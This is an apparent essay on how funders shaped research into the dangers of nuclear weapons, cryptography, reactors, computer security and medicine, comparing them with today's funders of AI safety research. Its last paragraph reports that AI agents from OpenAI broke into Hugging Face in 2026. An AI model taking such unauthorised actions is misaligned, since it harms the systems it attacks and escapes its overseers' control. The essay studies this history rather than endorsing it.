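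ARPA had no laboratories or factories, so a new way of sharing a computer would be useful to the armed services only if a manufacturer learned about it and sold machines that worked that way. Secrecy would also have made it harder to recruit academics, whose careers depended on publication. The Soviet Union could read the same papers, but ARPA's managers may reasonably have thought that the much larger American computer industry would make better use of them.

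ARPA had an even stronger reason to keep its networking research open, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Researchers who used the ARPANET came to share an understanding of the technology and a set of standards, which they encouraged others to adopt. According to the National Research Council, this gave the Internet Protocol an important early lead over competing ways of connecting networks. The council's account describes the results of openness and doesn't prove that ARPA's managers foresaw them.

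### Cryptography without a monopoly

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications that it intercepts, and protects American ones. Its work is easier when foreigners use weak codes, so it had much to lose if researchers published strong ones. But in the 1970s it did not employ or fund the academics who were starting to study cryptography.

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key in advance. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed the RSA algorithm, a practical way to do this. It relies on the fact that it is easy for a computer to multiply two large prime numbers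 but very hard to recover them from the product.

British government cryptographers had found the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, and the NSA also regarded them as classified. The NSA had seen Rivest's application for the NSF grant that helped to pay for RSA, but according to its own internal history, the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The grant left Rivest free to choose his problem, so the NSA saw nothing in the application to object to.

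In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter from Joseph Meyer about a conference it was planning at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own, although according to the NSA's history he had already pushed the same idea inside the agency.

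The letter had no official force, but it frightened people. Rivest stopped mailing copies of his paper for a time, on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and the university would defend him, but that it couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman presented two students' papers while they stood beside him on the stage, because a long court case would have been harder on a student than on a professor with tenure. Nobody was prosecuted.

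The government's one legal power over private inventors was to put a secrecy order on a patent application. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. Under the order, he could be imprisoned for two years and fined $10,000 if he disclosed how the device worked. The government withdrew the order that June, after protests and newspaper reports.

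The NSA also tried to use funding to influence cryptography research. Mitchel Wallerstein's 1982 account, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a 1977 agreement under which the NSF would send the NSA any cryptography proposals for comment, but would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons. (Wallerstein is not the nuclear historian Wellerstein.) In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that the NSA might fund the work instead.

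Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSF told Adleman it could not pay for the cryptographic part of his work. He protested, fearing that the NSA might classify his results if he took its money. In December the NSF approved his proposal on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a change.

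The AEC and the NSA both wanted secrecy, but the AEC was better able to impose it because weapons physicists needed its uranium and its clearance. Cryptographers needed only a computer and a modest grant, and another agency was willing to fund them.

### Voluntary review

Inman also considered asking Congress for more power. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. Diffie and Landau compare the government's aim to the "born classified" control it already had over nuclear information. But Congress and President Carter's administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research, and the proposal made no progress.

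Admiral Inman then tried persuasion at the University of California at Berkeley, where he argued with hostile professors for an hour and achieved nothing. The vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, then asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say how they would deal with the problem. The discussion improved and led to an NSF-funded study group of academics and one NSA lawyer.

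In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could suggest changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. The group's members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed, so they worked on the assumption that some was. Davida, a member, dissented and told the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". He objected partly because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

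The reviewers interfered very little. Authors had submitted about 46 papers by 1982 according to Wallerstein, or 35 according to Landau, and both say the NSA raised concerns about only two. Landau also found that cryptography proposals to the NSF had grown by 10%, the same rate as proposals in other areas of theoretical computer science. That is some evidence against a chilling effect, although she thought it was too soon to tell. The review system lasted about a decade, until cryptography had too many uses and too many people working on it.

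Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA had more influence through money and technical standards. Inman obtained a promise that the Office of Naval Research, which had helped fund RSA, would consult the NSA about similar grants in future. The NSA also started its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first to apply. The programme brought new money into the field, but the NSA had an interest in some discoveries not being made.

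In the mid-1970s the government was also choosing a standard encryption method for its own computers. IBM designed the method, which banks later adopted. The NSA strengthened part of the design but asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made trying every key 256 times easier. A 48-bit key would have made it about 65,000 times easier. The government published the standard without disclosing how the NSA had influenced it. In 1979 Inman publicly said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it.

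### Export controls and Directive 189

The arms-export rules in Meyer's letter were part of a wider dispute about whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel led by Texas Instruments executive Fred Bucy had argued that the United States should control technical know-how more tightly than finished products.

Universities became alarmed when officials applied such controls to unclassified research. In 1981 the presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested that export rules could stop them from publishing research on advanced chips or teaching the subject to foreign students. In August 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Pentagon objected.

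The Pentagon and the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Pentagon helped pay for the study, which produced one of the most effective arguments against the Pentagon's own controls. The panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

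In September 1985 President Reagan settled much of the dispute with National Security Decision Directive 189. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency wanted to keep federally funded research secret, it had to classify it, and it had to consider doing so before awarding the money, so researchers would know the terms before they started. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the policy as one that scientists had fought hard for.

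The directive protected less than its first policy statement suggests, because it allowed restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls were based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole.

The definition of fundamental research is also partly circular, because it covers basic and applied research whose results scientists "ordinarily" publish and share, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A university that accepts a contract giving the funder control over publication may therefore lose the protection for that project. The directive never covered research that a company pays for and keeps to itself, so it does not apply to the publication rules that AI developers set for their own staff.

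### Was some of the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons. D'Agostino (2021), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the reasoning behind Restricted Data: the bomb is so exceptional a threat to humanity that its secrets need a special legal category. Secrecy can also be worthwhile even if it only causes delay. Soviet spies obtained American designs, but most countries had no such spies, and knowing the principle of a hydrogen bomb is far from enough to build one. This argument supports secrecy about weapon designs much better than secrecy about reactors, which the 1946 definition of Restricted Data also covered.

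The NSA had serious reasons for secrecy too. Governments use encryption machines for decades, and some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. A paper that revealed a weakness could endanger years of messages before anyone replaced the machines. It could also prompt a foreign government to replace a code that the NSA was reading. The agency could hardly give examples without revealing which codes it had broken, so its critics couldn't judge how strong its case was.

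Hellman answered in 1977 that businesses and private citizens also needed protection, so weak commercial encryption was itself a danger to national security. Events have mostly supported him. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, and that he would now want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, concludes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that "the cryptologic world did not end." But the slow adoption that limited the damage was partly luck, and Hellman could not have known adoption would be slow when he decided to publish.

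Hellman later accepted that the NSA had a legitimate interest, and he voted for voluntary review. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did, but that during the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right. Researchers benefit from publishing much as intelligence agencies benefit from secrecy, so a scientist who has just made a discovery isn't a neutral judge of whether to release it.

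## What happened when a technology's promoters paid for research into its dangers?

The AEC had reasons unrelated to bombs for controlling information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to promote a nuclear power industry and to regulate that industry's safety, and it paid for much of the research into what could go wrong in a reactor. Of the earlier funders, it most resembles a frontier developer that studies the dangers of its own models, though it was a public agency with no investors to satisfy.

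Historians on the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one of the AEC's successors, wrote the most detailed accounts of this research. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) says that the NRC gave him complete access to documents and did not interfere. He often judges the AEC harshly, which supports his claim, although an agency may not mind criticism of the body it replaced.

### A promoter with a safety budget

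*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes regulation as one of the AEC's three main duties, alongside developing nuclear weapons and encouraging civilian uses of atomic energy. The other two duties took most of its money and attention. To help industry, the AEC offered to lend power companies their nuclear fuel, charging only for what they burned, and to let them use its laboratories (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986).

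The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed each application to build or run a reactor, with advice from the expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Neither group controlled the research budget. Most of the money for safety experiments came through the division that developed new reactors, so the regulators depended on the promoters for their evidence. Walker found that the promoters did not interfere directly in licensing, but that their wishes inevitably influenced the regulators. Hamblin (2023), in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, a review of a newer history of reactor risk, is more critical. He thinks that in the early years the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often deferred to manufacturers' preferences.

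### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on producing heat, called decay heat. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, decay heat can melt the core, which holds the fuel. An emergency core cooling system is a separate set of tanks, pumps and pipes that sprays or floods the core with water before it melts. A containment building surrounds the reactor and is supposed to hold in any radioactive material that gets out. Engineers call these layers of protection "defense in depth", as E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* explains.

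Experts were confident that the containment building of an early, small reactor would hold even if the core melted. By 1966 they had lost that confidence, because larger cores produced more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor. Protecting the public now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor.

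### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

The AEC had already had trouble with one study of a severe accident. WASH-740, a 1957 report by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an AEC contractor, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. It informed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government added $500 million of accident cover to the $60 million that private insurers would provide. In 1964, three years before the act was due to expire, Representative Chet Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the study. Holifield was a leading member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, and a commissioner promised an update.

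Some AEC officials hoped the update would produce lower damage estimates than the first study, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since 1957. But reactors had also grown. The first study assumed a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and the update assumed 1,000. Kenneth Downes, who led the Brookhaven team, imagined an accident in which the core melted, the safety equipment failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. Such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one early estimate put the deaths as high as 45,000.

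AEC officials pressed the scientists for milder assumptions. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the reactor development division, suggested without success that they study "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst one. Clifford Beck, the most senior scientist among the regulators, hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would offset the alarming consequences. He asked a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate that probability from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. The firm could say with 95% confidence only that the chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor per year.

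That is the figure one would expect from a record without catastrophes. If the yearly chance of one were 1 in 500, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without one would be (499/500)^1500, or about 5%. Any higher yearly chance would make the clean record even more surprising. The firm's analysts thought the real chance was smaller, but they didn't have enough data to show it.

The AEC needed an accident to look serious enough to justify government insurance, but it feared that the coal industry would use the figures against nuclear power. Beck showed the drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, whose reactor safety committee recommended sending Congress only a brief statement. One commissioner, John Palfrey, objected at first that the AEC would be treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear themselves.

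In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that major accidents had become less likely but that their consequences could be "substantially more" serious than the 1957 study had shown. The letter gave no figures. Palfrey went along with this, and told an opponent of nuclear power who asked for the study that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

Walker thinks engineers lost little, because the drafts contained no important discovery about reactor safety. He still calls the decision ill-advised, since the AEC consulted industry while misleading the public. The AEC had much more influence over how the study was worded than over its calculations. The Brookhaven scientists kept their pessimistic assumptions despite pressure from the AEC, their funder, but they drafted a summary so understated that Walker considers it close to misleading.

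Two years later the AEC was a little more open about another unwelcome report. It had asked a task force of experts, half of them from industry, to study emergency cooling. Their October 1967 report was the first official public admission that a melted core could break through containment. The AEC published the report, but issued a press release that did not reveal the findings and withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to find.

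### Safety money for the next reactor

The AEC planned to test emergency cooling at its site in Idaho, in a small reactor built for the Loss-of-Fluid Tests (LOFT). Researchers would break a pipe to see whether the emergency water reached the core. In 1967 they expected to begin these tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974, and the first test took place in December 1978. Utilities ordered and built dozens of large reactors in the meantime.

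Milton Shaw, who ran the reactor development division, was responsible for some of the delay. His main goal was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Breeders had their own safety problems, and when the budget tightened Shaw moved money to them from light-water reactors, the ordinary kind that utilities were already building near towns. Annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $7 million in the 1970 financial year, about as much as the light-water programme had lost, so the AEC's total spending on safety would not have shown the shift.

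The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted the breeder quickly and supported Shaw's choices. LOFT also suffered from poor management by its contractor, Phillips Petroleum, from a redesign in 1967 and from strict quality standards that Shaw imposed on the test reactor. The federal budget office asked why safety research should cost more each year when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged safe. That question is awkward for any promoter, because asking for more safety money can look like admitting that the product isn't safe yet.

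Private funders probably would not have done better either. Reactor manufacturers paid for some safety work on their own designs, but they thought much of the AEC's programme unnecessary and resisted sharing more of its cost. According to one member of the advisory committee's staff, they seemed to feel that the AEC should pay to answer questions it had raised. The AEC's priorities held back research on emergency cooling, but without its money there would probably have been less of that research.

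### When the experiments went wrong

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the new water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model had one cooling loop instead of several, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the computer programs used to evaluate emergency cooling had not predicted it.

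Soon afterwards, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reported that the metal tubes that hold the fuel became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or 35 minutes at 1,950. Manufacturers said that the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees. If the tubes become brittle and shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool.

The AEC tried to keep both results quiet while its own experts studied them, and at first it did not even tell the Joint Committee. Meanwhile, eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs because money was short. The *Washington Post* reported the failed tests in May 1971. By then the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had asked the White House budget office for emergency money, and he got $2 million.

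In June, before its experts had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the temperature of the fuel tubes to 2,300 degrees. Some plants had to reduce their power by 2% to 8%. The rules satisfied neither the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, nor some of the AEC's own researchers. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the limit would always prevent the tubes from becoming brittle.

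The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all reactors at once. The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. A short history by Walker and Thomas Wellock, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages and revealed divisions among the AEC's experts. Under cross-examination, researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho expressed doubts about rules that their funder was defending. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw left the agency. The final rules, announced that December, lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees.

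The AEC did not control what its researchers found, since its own laboratories produced the evidence that embarrassed it. It had more control over when they could run experiments and who heard about the results. The doubts of dissenters in the laboratories mostly stayed in internal letters and meetings until the press and the Union of Concerned Scientists took up the subject. Walker adds that the technical problems later proved solvable, and that the AEC's attempts to reassure people harmed it more than the tests had.

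### Gofman and Tamplin

The AEC's laboratories also studied the effects of radiation on health. Two scientists at its Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, became the agency's best-known critics. In 1969 Tamplin examined a claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout from bomb tests had killed large numbers of infants. He concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold, but that fallout might still have caused up to 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, liked the criticism of Sternglass but thought Tamplin's own estimates were wrong. He urged Tamplin to publish the estimates separately, in a technical journal. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not stop him from publishing them with the criticism.

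That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the average dose that federal rules allowed, 0.17 rads a year, it would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases annually. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. They worked from the known effects of high doses, assuming that a small dose does proportionally less harm, and had no new measurements.

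Most radiation experts disagreed with Gofman and Tamplin, partly because nobody expected the whole population to receive the full permitted dose. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1% of that allowed in gases. One AEC commissioner estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the full permitted dose would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. That was well below Gofman and Tamplin's later figure, but the committee agreed that the limit was higher than it needed to be.

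The commissioners decided not to restrict what Gofman and Tamplin said, partly because they feared that good scientists would stop working for the AEC. But Roger Batzel, a manager at Livermore, made Tamplin revise a conference paper that called for a pause in building reactors. In 1970 the laboratory moved eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff to other work. It blamed budget cuts, but other groups lost far fewer people, and Gofman's lost only two of twelve. Walker concludes that the reduction was retaliatory "in intent and effect", though he could not establish whether the commissioners had approved it.

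Walker also criticizes Gofman and Tamplin. They called their opponents incompetent and dishonest, made mistakes about the existing rules and presented disputed assumptions as facts. But they helped change policy. The AEC's regulatory staff had wanted tighter limits before the dispute began, and the Joint Committee had blocked them. In June 1971 the AEC overrode the committee's objections and proposed design targets about a hundred times stricter than the existing limits, although Gofman and Tamplin had originally asked for limits only ten times stricter.

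### Why Congress split the agency

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg in 1971, told the industry that the agency would no longer fight its battles and would act as a referee. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving reactor development to the Energy Research and Development Administration and reactor regulation to the NRC.

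Concern about safety was only part of the reason for the reform. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and, presumably, do it faster. The industry had also complained about delays. The reform was therefore supported by people who wanted more nuclear power as well as by those who wanted less. It did give safety officials the final decision on regulatory questions, which they had not had inside the AEC.

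### A method that outlasted its summary

Before it was abolished, the AEC had commissioned another study of severe accidents. It still did not know how likely one was, as critics had pointed out since the 1950s. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the likelihood with help from AEC staff.

With no catastrophes to count, Rasmussen's team divided an accident into steps and estimated the chance of each. In a made-up example, a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and containment fails for one melted core in ten. Multiplying these gives one large release of radioactivity in a million reactor-years. To estimate the chance that a system such as emergency cooling fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back through every combination of broken parts and human errors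 that could cause it.

The multiplication gives the wrong answer if a single event can cause several failures at once. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, including its backups.

The final report appeared that October and concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures, air crashes and other hazards. Critics said that it had missed many routes to an accident and that its data did not support its summary. The NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report. In September 1978 the panel reported that the method was sound and deserved wider use, but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty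 of its estimates. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it considered the summary a poor description of the report. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

The Lewis panel also noted that the NRC's research priorities did not reflect Rasmussen's finding that small leaks and operators' mistakes were important causes of risk. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

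For more than a decade researchers had worried most about a sudden break in the largest pipe. In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, an industry representative, complained that the AEC spent too much effort on improbable accidents and too little on "realistic" ones. He had an interest in saying so, and he used the argument against research that was worth doing, but Three Mile Island suggests that he was partly right. A promoter of nuclear power had ordered and paid for the study that pointed most clearly to the neglected risks.

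Another promoter, the engineer Chauncey Starr, helped to found the wider discipline of risk analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, credit him with the first formal methods for deciding how much risk from a technology society should accept, and say that engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems against precedents from that period. In the early 1960s, while president of the reactor company Atomics International, Starr said that a nuclear plant might be 150,000 times safer than a fossil-fuel plant. But he also held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers are now making that decision themselves.

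### Computer security and the protection of secrets

The Pentagon was in a similar position with computers. Its research agency, ARPA, had promoted time-sharing, but on a shared computer a user without the right clearance might read somebody else's secrets. The military then paid for much of the early research on preventing this. Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger describe this history in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

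In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked for the non-profit MITRE Corporation under an Air Force contract, began to publish a mathematical model of the problem. It has two main rules. A user may not read anything classified above her clearance. A user working at one level may not write to a lower one, because otherwise she, or a malicious program running in her name, could copy a secret into a file that anyone can read. The rules protect little besides secrecy. In the model's basic form, a clerk with a low clearance may add false information to a top-secret file, even though he may not read it.

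Because the rules were exact, researchers could try to prove mathematically that a computer's design obeyed them. The Pentagon's 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the "Orange Book", graded systems from D, the lowest, to A1, which required a formal proof that the design fitted a model of the security policy. Manufacturers who wanted to sell to the military had a reason to aim for a good grade, so the criteria influenced research through procurement as well as grants.

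In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses had a different security problem from the military's. A company may want to keep its accounts private, but it worries more about someone changing them improperly, through fraud or by mistake. Clark and Wilson based their model on two old bookkeeping practices. The first is to let people change records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, such as entering every payment in two accounts that must balance. The second is to divide a task among several people, so that whoever orders the goods can't also confirm their arrival and approve the payment.

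To enforce this, a computer has to check which program a person is using on which data. A clearance doesn't help, because an accountant who is allowed to see the payroll may still steal from it. Clark and Wilson concluded that the Orange Book's controls were not enough for commercial use.

The military had supported some work on the problem. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE and also with Air Force support, had published a model for keeping unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. Clark had worked on the internet for years with Pentagon money. Businesses could also have paid for research on their own needs much earlier than they did. Military funding therefore left room for research on improper changes, but the Pentagon's criteria made secrecy the standard problem and formal proof the most prestigious solution. Researchers still use descendants of those proof methods, including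 on software unrelated to military secrets.

### What medicine can measure

Historians have to judge a funder's influence on reactor safety and computer security research case by case. But in medicine, companies and other funders have paid for thousands of studies of similar treatments, so researchers can measure how much sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product.

The most thorough estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the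 independent studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the sponsored ones would report that the treatment worked and 67% would reach a favourable conclusion.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and independent studies on most standard measures of quality, and sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The gap may come from choices that these measures don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It could also arise innocently if companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. The wording of conclusions is harder to excuse, because they matched the results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

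These figures describe what studies found, but funders can also influence which studies are done. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), a scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, covers 36 studies of this influence without combining their results into one number. In 19 of them, researchers compared research topics by funder and found that companies favoured subjects that could lead to products. Ten used surveys or interviews, in which scientists were generally aware that sponsors might influence their priorities. The other seven used companies' internal documents to show how industries had promoted topics that helped them in court or with regulators. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research could be sound and still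 draw attention away from cigarettes.

Most of this evidence compares topics at one point in time, so it can't show whether company money drew scientists away from other questions or paid for extra work on products while other research continued as before.

The medical figures are hard to apply to reactors or AI for two further reasons. First, independent researchers can often buy a drug and test it themselves, but few people outside the AEC and the manufacturers could test a reactor's emergency cooling, so there were hardly any independent results to compare with theirs. Second, drug trials usually test whether a treatment works, and Lundh and colleagues' clearest finding concerns benefits. For harms, they could combine only four papers. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harm, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true effect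 could be large, absent or in the opposite direction.

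## Who pays for AI safety research, and how like the earlier funders are they?

Frontier developers, like the AEC, pay for research into the dangers of their own technology and control the equipment that research needs, which for AI safety is the most capable models. Outside the companies, AI safety research depends mostly on a small number of philanthropists, several of whom have invested in AI companies.

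### What developers spend

There is no reliable public figure for how much frontier developers spend on safety research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has broken down the spending of three developers but could not separate out safety research. It estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

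A developer's published figure for safety spending would depend on what it counted. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon makes the model less dangerous but also easier to sell to cautious customers, so two honest accountants could give very different figures for the same company. Even a small share of these budgets would be large by the standards of outside funders, though. If Anthropic had spent a little over 4% of its 2025 total on safety, a percentage chosen only for illustration, it would have matched the largest philanthropic funder.

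### The philanthropic map

That funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists Coefficient Giving alongside a dozen others. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects, is one of the smaller funders on the list.

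| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
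| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

By these figures, the total rises from about $570 million to $1.85 billion in a year and Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, but many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's $1 billion is its 2026 allocation for catastrophic risks, which may cover more than AI. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is especially uncertain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. By November it had not published a list of the grants.

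The field also depends more on a few people than its number of funders suggests. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the other $34 million, and both men have put money into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient, however, has started to draw on more donors. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of that came from donors other than her and her husband.

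Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world decide where the money goes. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient, so it has an interest in Coefficient's success.

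Coefficient influences the research agenda partly by naming topics, as the NIH does in its requests for applications. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), described 21 research areas, marking the funder's favourites with a star and topics that would face "a high bar" with a dagger. But Coefficient also gives organisations general support, which lets them choose their own projects and is closer to Licklider's broad grants at ARPA.

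Small grants may matter more than one would expect from their size. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. Coefficient supports BlueDot and has handed it a programme for people changing careers. Myers found that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change topics, so a funder may get more influence for its money by helping newcomers choose their first topic.

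### Redwood and the incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the break-in, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on alignment. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November.

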